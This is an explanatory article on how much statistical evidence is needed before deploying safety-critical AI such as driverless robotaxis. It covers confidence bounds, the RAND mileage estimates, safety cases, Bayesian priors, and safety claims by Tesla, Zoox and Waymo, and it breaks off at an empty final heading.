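# How Much Evidence Is Needed to Deploy a Safety-Critical AI System

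## What has to be shown before a safety-critical AI system is deployed?

An AI system is safety-critical when its mistakes can kill, injure or cause comparable harm. Examples include driverless cars and software that prescribes medicines. Deciding whether to deploy such systems is hard because they may fail only rarely, and tests are least likely to reveal the worst harms. The people who decide use statistics, safety engineering and a fair amount of judgement about how much risk is acceptable, but they have no agreed method for combining these.

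In November 2026, the self-driving company Nuro, the carmaker Lucid and the ride-hailing company Uber announced that they had begun testing robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody in the driver's seat. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that more than 100 of the cars had been on public roads in San Francisco and Houston since January, always with a human supervisor on board. The companies plan to carry paying passengers in early 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that the supervised cars injured no one in those ten months. Would that justify removing the supervisor?

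The company first has to define a failure, the harmful event it will count. Here a failure is a crash that injures somebody; fatal crashes would need a separate count. Exposure is the amount of operation over which failures are counted, measured in miles for cars and in patients, decisions or queries for other systems. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. A finite test cannot determine this rate exactly. It can only give an upper bound, the highest rate that the data do not rule out at a stated confidence, usually 95%. The company then compares this bound with a benchmark, which for cars is generally the crash rate of human drivers. Even if the test records no failures, the upper bound is above zero, and after a short test it may be far above the benchmark.

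The comparison also holds only for the operating conditions the system is approved for, such as places, weather, speeds and users (the car industry calls these the "operational design domain"). Nuro's California permit for driverless testing covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, at up to 45 mph, day or night, according to Electrek. Miles driven in Houston are evidence about driving in those counties only to the extent that conditions are similar. In supervised testing, a safety driver can also brake or steer before a mistake becomes a crash, so the results reflect the car and the person together. Kothari adds that the driverless cars have newer hardware and software than the cars in the earlier phase. The clean record would still be some evidence about the driverless cars, but somebody has to argue how much weight it deserves given these differences.

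### Why a good average is not enough

Developers of ordinary AI products tend to report accuracy, the share of cases the system gets right. If perception software recognises 99.99% of pedestrians, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 100 pedestrians a day misses ten people a day. Nearly all of these misses are harmless, because the pedestrian is on the pavement or the car detects them a moment later, but very occasionally one is fatal. Accuracy counts harmless and fatal misses equally. Raising it to 99.999% could leave the number of fatal misses unchanged if they cluster in situations that the test set hardly contains.

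In July 2026, a robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, did not register thick smoke in Las Vegas and drove into the scene of a fire that was still burning. Zoox then recalled its whole fleet of 105 cars, as The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) recounts. According to the recall report filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), all of them had the defect. The faulty software had been on the road since April, but the flaw mattered only in heavy smoke, so an average over all driving would barely have shown it.

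With simpler software, engineers can also write down what the program must do in every state and check that it does. For example, a lift controller must never run the motor with the doors open, and the doors and motor have few enough states that someone can check them all. Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like to a camera in this way, so developers train the system on examples. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, point out that meeting requirements establishes a property such as safety only if the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Developers cannot write complete requirements for driving on public roads. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that cars drive in a practically open world, where developers cannot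 foresee every scenario or the right reaction to it.

Testing more scenarios helps, but it is hard to know when to stop. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed practitioners at nine companies in six countries, and none reported an established method for deciding when they had covered enough scenarios. One described models that behaved differently after engineers compressed them to fit the vehicle's computer, so the deployed software can behave differently from the software that was tested. Nine interviews, seven of them arranged through the researchers' contacts, are limited evidence about an industry. However, *Safe to Deploy* (2025), from Waymo, the largest US operator, similarly acknowledges that companies have no consensus on how to make the case that a car is ready.

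### What standard should the system meet?

If nobody can check the system against a full specification, some risk will remain, and the decision to deploy depends on how much is acceptable. The United States has no federal performance standard for autonomous vehicles, so developers largely decide what is acceptable themselves, as Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes.

Aviation regulators use an absolute rate. Under their guidance for airliners, a failure condition that could destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with a tenth of those due to the aircraft's systems. Regulators divided the resulting rate of one in ten million by 100, because they assumed that an airliner has around a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. A billion hours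 is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers don't demonstrate the rate by flying. They calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts and from backups that are unlikely to fail together. An absolute limit has the advantage that it doesn't change with how well human pilots or drivers perform. But the calculation doesn't carry over easily to learned systems, because if one copy of a neural network fails to detect smoke, an identical copy probably will too.

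Most developers and regulators prefer to compare automated cars with human drivers. Nolte and colleagues report that United Nations and European Union rules for automated vehicles treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Zoox (2026) aims higher, at "significantly safer" than a human driver. It creates a human benchmark from federal crash and mileage data, which it breaks down by road speed and weights to match the roads its robotaxis use. It then predicts how many miles its own cars will drive per collision, injury crash and fatal crash, and compares these figures with the benchmark.

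This standard requires two failure rates instead of one. Both are uncertain, and both must cover the same kind of failure on the same kind of road. The standard also doesn't specify which human drivers to compare against. National crash statistics include drunk and exhausted drivers. The UN wording excludes them, as does one of Waymo's internal tests, which uses a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. A car could therefore be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. "Significantly" is just as vague. The Next Web notes that Zoox never defines how much safer that is and does not publish the rate its fleet has reached.

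The broadest standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For Bloomfield and colleagues, the case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute, so the writers break it into smaller claims that can each be tested. They also look for "defeaters", which are reasons to disbelieve a claim or to doubt the support for it. In the Nuro example, a crash caused by the software would count against the claim that the car drives safely. The hardware upgrade makes the miles driven before it weaker evidence that the upgraded car is safe, even though it gives no reason to think the car is dangerous.

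Self-driving companies have adopted the safety case. The truck developer Aurora says in *Welcome to Safety Case 101* that a completed case enables the decision to remove the vehicle operator. Uber promised that Nuro would build one "across dozens of categories", according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid's robotaxis will debut in the Bay Area in 2026*. The usual conclusion of such a case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) breaks that phrase into twelve criteria. One compares predicted collision rates with an adjusted human benchmark, so the human standard remains part of the safety case. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they should not.

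The developers disagree about whether all this can be combined into a single number. Zoox adds up the risks from software, vehicle and operations into one estimate, which must meet its target before any safety-relevant change goes on the road. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative sum of risks from such different sources "is not currently achievable", and Waymo's reviewers instead weigh the criteria together. Zoox's approach is easier to check in principle, because a prediction in miles per event can turn out wrong. But its estimate leaves out any hazard that nobody thought to include, and Zoox concedes that a metric based on likelihood and severity does not adequately cover rare collision-avoidance scenarios. It tests those separately in simulation, where the robotaxi must do at least as well as a human driver. Neither company's document gives its numerical targets, so outsiders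 can examine the reasoning but cannot confirm the conclusions.

Another weakness is that the company that writes the safety case usually wants to deploy. Before Zoox published its framework, Peter Kurdock of the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained to Fortune (2026) that "there really was no data behind the promises". The framework partly answers that objection, since it gives the method but not the results. Partners can also object, as when the truck maker PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because of prototype parts in the base vehicle. Aurora maintained in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that its safety case, with nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, showed no need for a person there. The number of tests is evidence of considerable effort, but PACCAR cannot tell from it whether the tests covered the parts it was worried about.

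### No failures, a low failure rate, and a net benefit

Companies and their critics often confuse three claims that need different kinds of support. "We have seen no failures" is a claim about the past that a log can establish. "The failure rate is below the limit" is an inference about future driving, and it depends on how much the system has already driven and how closely that driving resembled the planned use. "The benefits outweigh the risks" also requires a judgment about how much the benefits are worth, and to whom.

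Driving a few million miles without a death is weak evidence that a vehicle's fatality rate is low. Zoox's Qi Hommes told Axios that three million miles gave the company "quite a high confidence" in its analytical prediction. That is plausible for collisions of all kinds, which are common enough to count. The regulator had logged 123 involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026. Deaths are much rarer, at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles on US roads. A fleet with ten times that death rate would still average only 0.36 deaths in three million miles, and would have about a 70% chance of recording none.

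A low failure rate does not settle whether a system is worth having. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2020 paper, recommends assessing risk and comparing the result with criteria for tolerable risk when safety has to be balanced against cost or other aspects of performance. Such criteria often include a middle band in which a hazard is acceptable only if the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means that reducing it further would cost far more than it was worth. Under that rule, a car could beat the human benchmark and still be unacceptable if a cheap fix would make it safer. Conversely, a diagnostic system that errs more often than a specialist may do a lot of good where there is no specialist.

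### The two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides whether to deploy a system can err by deploying an unsafe one or by holding back a safe one. The first error injures people, many of whom never agreed to take part, such as pedestrians. It may also reduce public trust in better systems. The second leaves people with what they had before, which on US roads means human drivers and crashes that kill about 40,000 people a year. If driverless cars would prevent some of those deaths, more people die each year that deployment is delayed, though nobody can name the people who would have been saved. That probably makes the second error easier to commit, since a regulator will face questions about a robotaxi that killed someone but very few about one that was never deployed.

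A system can also be designed too cautiously. A car that brakes for every ambiguous shadow gives up mobility for safety. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers have to balance the two, which means accepting some risk. They warn that rules written with zero risk in mind leave developers legally exposed and could, at worst, keep the technology off the road.

For a given body of evidence, a stricter standard makes it less likely that an unsafe system is deployed but more likely that a safe one is held back. More evidence can reduce both risks, but some of it comes only from driving without a supervisor, so the size of the first deployment matters. Suppose each robotaxi covers 50,000 miles a year and the fleet turns out to be twice as deadly as human drivers. The expected number of extra deaths a year would be 0.06 with 100 cars and about 21 with the 35,000 that Uber plans.

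## How much testing does it take to bound a rare failure rate?

Suppose the supervised robotaxis in San Francisco and Houston drove a combined million miles without injuring anyone. A perfect car would produce that record, but a car that injures someone every two million miles on average would also produce it about 60% of the time. A car that injures someone every 100,000 miles on average would have about a one in 22,000 chance of producing it. The usual way to turn a clean record into an upper bound is to find the failure rate at which the record would have been surprisingly lucky, and rule out every higher rate.

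### Deriving the bound

Treat each mile as a trial that ends in a failure with probability p. The chance that one mile passes cleanly is 1 − p. If the miles are independent, so that a failure in one does not change the odds in another, the chance of two clean miles is (1 − p)², and the chance of n clean miles is (1 − p)ⁿ. This shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

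(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3 and the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a million miles without a failure give an upper bound of three failures per million miles. Halving that bound takes twice as many failure-free miles. The rule applies to any kind of exposure. If a prescribing system treats 300 patients without a serious error, the data rule out error rates above about 1%.

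*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, or 0.77 per million. The imaginary robotaxis could therefore be injuring people at about four times the human rate, and a clean record would still be unremarkable. The gap is much wider for deaths, since three per million miles is 250 times the US fatality rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million.

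### What the 95% refers to

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that 95% confidence in a bound means a system whose true failure rate is above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. People often read it as a 95% probability that the system they tested has a failure rate below the bound, which is a different claim and can be badly wrong.

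Suppose 100 developers each run the same zero-failure test. Ten have cars that practically never fail, and the other 90 have cars with a failure rate just above the limit. All ten good cars pass, along with about 5% of the bad ones, which is four or five cars. Nearly a third of the cars that pass are therefore bad, although the developer of each one can truthfully report 95% confidence. If 90 of the 100 cars had been good, fewer than 1% of those that passed would be bad. To calculate the probability that a car is safe from its test result, an assessor also needs a probability from before the test, which Bayesian methods include.

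After a short test, the upper bound on the failure rate is high even for a safe system, so a bound of three injuries per million miles is not an estimate of the car's actual injury rate.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. The 3 in the rule of three becomes 0.7 at 50% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, so two companies with identical records could publish bounds that differ more than sixfold. The 5% chance of a lucky pass also applies only to a single test planned in advance. A developer who repeats a failed test until it comes out clean gets another chance of a lucky pass each time.

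### What happens when there are failures

Large fleets do crash, so the method must also work when there are failures. Let m be the expected number of failures during the test, which is the failure rate times the miles driven. Under the same assumptions, and when failures are rare, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k failures as e⁻ᵐ mᵏ/k!. For zero failures this is e⁻ᵐ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3, in agreement with the rule of three. After one failure, the upper bound on m is 4.74, the value at which the chance of one failure or none, e⁻ᵐ(1 + m), falls to 5%. Dividing this bound by the miles driven gives the upper bound on the failure rate.

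| Failures in the test | Upper bound on expected failures | Miles needed to show fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Chance that a car with half that death rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 31% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 39% |
| 5 | 10.51 | 964 million | 57% |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion | 77% |

The first failure raises the bound on the failure rate by 58% and the second raises it by another 33%, so a single crash weakens the case for a system but does not refute it.

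The last column shows the test's statistical power, which is the chance that a system that is good enough will pass. A zero-failure test has poor power. Cars that kill half as often as human drivers would still be expected to kill one or two people in 275 million miles, and they would fail the test 78% of the time. To improve the odds of passing, a developer can plan a longer test that allows some deaths. The developer must fix the number allowed beforehand, because raising it after each death would give the system extra chances to pass.

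Google's early test cars show how little a short record with a few failures can establish. Kalra and Paddock report that the cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. Two failures in 1.3 million miles give an upper bound of 4.8 injury crashes per million miles. They also give a lower bound of about 0.27, below which two or more failures would have been surprising. The human figure of 0.77 is well inside that range, so the cars might have been anywhere from three times safer than human drivers to six times more dangerous. The comparison is rough because the human figure counts injured people rather than injury crashes. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, whose study Kalra and Paddock cite, accordingly drew no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

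### The three questions in the RAND report

Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles of driving it would take to prove that autonomous cars are safe. They split this into three questions because "prove" can mean several things.

*Driving to Safety* first calculates how many failure-free miles would show that the failure rate is no higher than a benchmark. The formula is n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence and R is the chance of getting through a mile without a failure. This is the equation behind the rule of three, rearranged to give miles. For the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer at 95% confidence is 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 mph. With the more recent rate of about 1.2, the distance falls to 250 million miles, because a higher death rate among human drivers takes fewer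 miles to test against.

A developer may also want to know the fatality rate itself, say to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below some limit. When a fleet has x failures, chance moves that count up or down by roughly the square root of x, so the relative error shrinks as failures accumulate. The number of miles needed is n = (z/δ)²/λ, where λ is the failure rate per mile, δ is the relative precision wanted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 20% precision, the fleet has to record (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

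Third, they ask how many miles would show that the cars are better than human drivers by a given amount. If h is the human rate and λ is the cars' true rate, the required number of miles is n = λ × (z/(h − λ))². The value of z is 1.645, because only an error in one direction counts against the claim. For cars that are 20% safer than human drivers, the answer is about 5 billion miles. Because the difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, small improvements take far more miles to demonstrate than large ones.

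Even 5 billion miles would often not be enough. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 54 people and the safer cars about 43. The difference is statistically significant only if the cars kill about 43 people or fewer, and they would exceed that number roughly half the time, so the test has 50% power. Kalra and Paddock calculate that raising the power to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles. For a 5% improvement, it takes 215 billion.

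Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the distances for them are shorter:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
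| Rate 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone. That still holds for deaths, but fleets have grown so much since 2016 that they can now cover the miles needed for injuries. Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). At that pace, a fleet would take more than 50 years to cover the 11 billion miles needed for deaths, but under ten months to cover the 161 million needed for injuries. However, Waymo's miles come from a service that already carries passengers, so they can justify expanding it but were not available when somebody had to decide whether to start it.

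Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that the RAND figures are also optimistic because they treat the human rate as known, and uncertainty about that rate increases the number of test miles needed. The US fatality rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and one study they cite suggests that a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported.

A more modest goal requires less testing. Kalra and Paddock mention that society might accept cars that are at most slightly worse than human drivers, provided that everyone expects them to be better. Statisticians call a test of that standard a non-inferiority test. If the cars are actually 20% safer and the test only has to exclude a death rate more than 10% above the human one, the distance required falls from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion, which is still far more than anyone can drive before launch.

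### Older results on ultra-reliable software

Computer scientists had reached similar conclusions about aircraft software more than twenty years earlier. The standard references are two 1993 papers, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini.

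Some safety targets, such as aviation's, allow only one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the software. Running 1,000 copies side by side cuts this to 342 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether an aircraft could avoid the testing problem by running versions of the same program written separately by several teams and taking a vote on their outputs. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and did so independently, they would fail together only once in ten billion hours. But experiments had already found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The rate of joint failure therefore has to be measured, and measuring such a rare event runs into the same testing problem.

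Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to argue that someone who starts with no strong beliefs about a program, then watches it run for some time without failing, can give it roughly even odds of running for the same time again. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify about even odds for the next thousand hours, but are almost no help in predicting the next billion.

Zhao and colleagues summarise these results as showing that failure-free operation alone cannot give enough confidence within any feasible amount of testing. This does not mean that the software is unreliable, but anyone who believes its failure rate is one in a billion must have other grounds for it.

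At an average of 25 mph, 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in about 3.3 million hours, which makes the target for cars 300 times less demanding than the one for aviation. A large commercial fleet can therefore eventually gather meaningful data on deaths, though no airliner program could do the equivalent. But developers hope to do much better than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a successful autonomous car might have one fatal event in ten billion miles, and showing that by driving would take 30 billion miles without a death.

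### What Tesla's unsupervised miles show

In July 2026 Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. If the claim is accurate, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 7.9 notable incidents per million miles.

Whether 7.9 is high depends on what "notable" means, and Tesla gave no definition. The bound is about four times the corresponding human rate in the RAND report if a notable incident is any crash that would normally reach the police, about ten times if it is one that injures somebody, and more than 600 times if it is one that kills somebody. Under any of these definitions, 380,000 clean miles are too few to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers, but they do not suggest that the cars are less safe.

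The wording of Tesla's claim also changed. Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, as claiming "zero incidents" for the unsupervised fleet in April. By July, he said that any reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Teslas. EVWire describes two such crashes in Texas from the federal reports for mid-June to mid-July. In both, another driver caused the collision and nobody was hurt. If those two count, the upper bound on the crash rate rises from 7.9 to about 17 per million miles.

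It may be reasonable to exclude crashes in which a car was hit while stationary, but the human benchmark must then exclude them too, and ordinary crash statistics include them. Also, if a company decides what counts as notable after seeing the incidents, a count of zero is no longer surprising, and the 5% calculation becomes meaningless.

Some criticism of Tesla mixes up numbers in a similar way. Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026) contrasts the "zero notable incidents" with at least 17 incidents in government documents. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells Tesla accessories, reports that all 17 happened with a human safety monitor in the car. If so, they count against the supervised miles, not the unsupervised ones.

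By early September the total had passed a million unsupervised miles, which would lower the bound to three per million miles if the record was still clean. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, noted that Tesla had not released a breakdown by city or detailed safety data, so outsiders could not check the record.

Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, in October, was a clear improvement because Tesla specified which events it counted. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reports 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) with no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. Tesla expected human drivers to have nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance. If the cars had injury crashes at that human rate, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻⁹, or about one in 8,000. On Tesla's benchmark,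 we can be 95% confident that the cars' injury-crash rate is no more than a third of the human rate.

The weak point is the benchmark. Nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is 2.9 per million, nearly four times the RAND figure for reported injuries. Some of the difference is expected, since robotaxis work on city streets and the RAND figure covers all US roads. But at the RAND rate, human drivers would be expected to injure only 2.4 people over this distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have a 9% chance of injuring nobody, which misses the 5% threshold. With RAND's adjustment for unreported injuries, the chance is 4%, which just meets it. The same clean record is therefore overwhelming, suggestive or borderline evidence, depending on which human rate is used. There is also some doubt about the exposure, because DoNews lists California among the places covered, and James notes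 that Tesla still has to keep a safety monitor in its cars there.

Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles on December 2. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the figure includes supervised driving. If every mile was unsupervised and no one was injured, the upper bound on the injury crash rate would be 0.3 per million miles, well below even the lower human figure. For deaths, ten million miles without one would still leave an upper bound 25 times the human rate.

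### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that each mile carries the same probability of failure and that the miles are independent. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumptions, which they say may not hold but are an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. Analysts can often work out how much a violation would affect the results.

A bound on the failure rate depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without a failure, 1% of them in heavy rain. The bound for driving as a whole is three failures per million miles. But all of the risk might lie in heavy rain, where the fleet has driven only 10,000 miles and the bound is 300 per million. If the company then moves to a city where 10% of driving is in heavy rain, the test is consistent with an overall rate as high as 30 per million, ten times the original bound. Tesla's service runs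 from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to DoNews, so its record contains no direct evidence about driving at 3 a.m., however many miles it covers.

The failure rate can also change over time. If the software improves steadily, a bound calculated from all past miles is too pessimistic for the current car. If the company expands into harder places, the bound may be too optimistic. The pseudonymous blogger Motorhead argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have lately grown faster than its miles. This is one critic's reading of the federal reports, but if it is right, including the early miles makes the current cars look safer than they are.

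Software updates raise the question of whether the count of test miles should restart at zero. Suppose it does, and a company releases a new version every six weeks and drives 558,000 miles a week, Lambert's figure for Tesla's best week up to October. Each version would drive about 3.3 million miles before the next replaced it, and its bound could not fall below 0.9 failures per million miles. Even at Waymo's pace, the bound would stay more than ten times above the human death rate, so a company that restarted the count at every update could not show an acceptable fatality rate by driving.

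Developers can fairly object that a new version shares most of its code with the old one. Zhao and colleagues offer an argument for counting the old version's miles as evidence for the new one. A car may have a simple safety subsystem, separate from the learned software, that stops the car when something goes wrong. If that subsystem keeps the overall failure rate low, changes to the learned software may matter little. They treat this only as a first approximation, since an update also changes which mistakes the subsystem has to catch. For a major update, or a move to another country, they assume that the failure rate has changed. They mention an earlier study in which the accident rate of autonomous vehicles looked constant over time, but don't consider it enough reason to assume a constant rate.

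Independence is probably the hardest assumption to defend for a fleet, because every car runs the same software. Zoox's smoke defect, for example, was present in all 105 of its cars. If each car encounters smoke at its own time and place, the failures are still independent and the formulas hold. Failures stop being independent when many cars meet the trigger together, as they might in a wildfire or after a faulty map update reaches the whole fleet overnight.

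Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day for 100 days without a failure. That is ten million miles, so the rule of three gives a bound of 0.3 failures per million miles. Now suppose that failures happen only on days when something affects the whole city, and that 20 cars crash on each such day. The independent trials are then days rather than miles, and 100 days without a failure can only show that these citywide events happen on less than about 3% of days. At 3%, the fleet would average 0.6 crashes a day over 100,000 miles, so the correct bound is six per million miles, 20 times the bound calculated from mileage.

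If failures come in groups of c, the bound is about 3c/n instead of 3/n. A clean record has no failures from which to measure c, so the developer has to estimate it from what the cars have in common. Putting twice as many cars on the same streets doubles the miles, but it also roughly doubles the number of cars that could fail on one bad day, so the bound stays about the same. Testing for twice as many days does lower the bound.

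## Can earlier evidence reduce the testing needed?

The rule of three gives the same bound for a car that engineers have checked for years and one they built last month if both have the same failure-free test record. Few people would trust the two cars equally. Bayesian methods let an assessor combine the test record with earlier evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test record.

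Suppose an assessor thinks a new car is equally likely to injure someone once in a million miles or once in ten million. A car with the higher rate has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without injuring anyone, and a car with the lower rate has a 90% chance. After a million injury-free miles, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the chance of that result at that rate, then rescales the two products to add up to one. The probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 71%, and after three million injury-free miles it reaches 94%. An assessor who had started with a 90% probability of the lower rate would be at 96% after the first million.

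### When a convenient prior decides the answer

A real car could have any failure rate, so the prior has to be a curve covering all possible rates. Statisticians often pick a standard curve that makes the mathematics easy. The uniform prior treats every failure probability per mile between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1.

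Taken literally, the uniform and Jeffreys priors are both absurd beliefs about a car. The uniform prior implies a 99% probability that it kills more than one person per 100 miles, and the Jeffreys prior implies a 50% probability that it kills more than one every two miles. A short record without deaths is enough to rule out such rates. After that, the prior still matters because of its shape close to zero, where the test can hardly distinguish one rate from another. To reach 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the uniform prior requires 275 million miles without a death, which matches the RAND figure. The Jeffreys prior requires about 176 million. The difference of about 100 million miles comes from the choice of prior, not from any evidence about the car.

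The choice of prior matters less with more failures. The gap between the two priors is 36% with no deaths. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, it shrinks to 18% after one death and 1% after 43. But a developer seeking permission to deploy will usually have a record with very few deaths or none.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that he or she can defend rather than a full prior distribution. One such belief might be "I am 90% confident that the fatality rate is below this target". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest final confidence, so the assessor can report that figure without having to decide which prior is right.

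Let p be the highest acceptable failure rate, e the stricter target the developers aimed for, and t the prior confidence that the car meets that target. If the test finds no failures, the worst-case prior has just two points. It puts probability t exactly at e, because a lower failure rate would make a clean record more likely and so raise the final confidence. It puts the remaining 1 − t just above p, where a car is unacceptable but as hard as possible for the test to expose. It puts no probability between e and p, because cars in that range would be acceptable and would raise the final confidence.

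After n clean miles, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p is at least

t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The odds that the car is acceptable are the first term of the denominator divided by the second. For small rates, this is very nearly t/(1 − t) × exp[n(p − e)]. Setting the odds equal to c/(1 − c), where c is the confidence wanted, and taking logarithms gives the number of clean miles:

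n ≈ ln[(c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − t)/t)] / (p − e)

In the main example of Zhao and colleagues, p is the human fatality rate, the developers aimed to be 100 times safer, and c is 95%. With t = 0.9, the logarithm is 0.747 and the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With t = 0.1 it is 476 million, which is far more than RAND asks for. The same formula gives the requirement for less ambitious targets:

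| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Target: 100 times safer than humans | Target: 10 times safer | Target: twice as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 524 million | 943 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 300 million | 540 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 76 million | 137 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Earlier evidence can reduce the testing needed, but mostly because it has already supplied much of the confidence required. The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who starts at 95% needs no test at all. The testing needed also differs surprisingly little between a target of 100 times safer and one of ten times safer, so developers who struggle to defend the first claim lose almost nothing by making the second.

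They do lose the chance to claim more later, because no amount of clean driving supports a bound below e. Suppose the developers want to show that the car is 200 times safer than human drivers. The belief that it is at least 100 times safer is compatible with its being exactly 100 times safer, so the worst-case prior gives the stronger claim a probability of zero. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise that probability. The developers could still show a fatality rate no more than 10% above the target, but this would take 69 billion clean miles, compared with 25 billion under the rule of three.

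An assessor who can defend more beliefs gets less pessimistic answers. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the stated beliefs approach a complete prior. The method is much more practical where the stakes are lower. If a farm vehicle is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 miles, and there is 90% prior confidence that it meets a target of once in 10,000, about 830 miles without failure are enough instead of 3,000.

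A regulator might care more about the expected number of deaths than about 95% confidence. This needs a different worst-case prior, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the wrong one gives overly optimistic results. Under their formula, with 90% prior confidence in the 100-times target, the worst-case expected fatality rate falls to the human level after only about 3.6 million clean miles. At that point there could still be a 4% chance that the car is 26 times as deadly as a human driver, a risk that a regulator could reasonably refuse to accept.

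The method is conservative about the prior, but it still assumes that miles are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures could, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. When the model allows for correlation and the prior evidence is weak, more failure-free runs can lower the conservative confidence instead of raising it, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). A long run of successes may mean that failures are rare, but it may also mean that the tests are too similar to count as separate evidence.

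### What one death does to the claim

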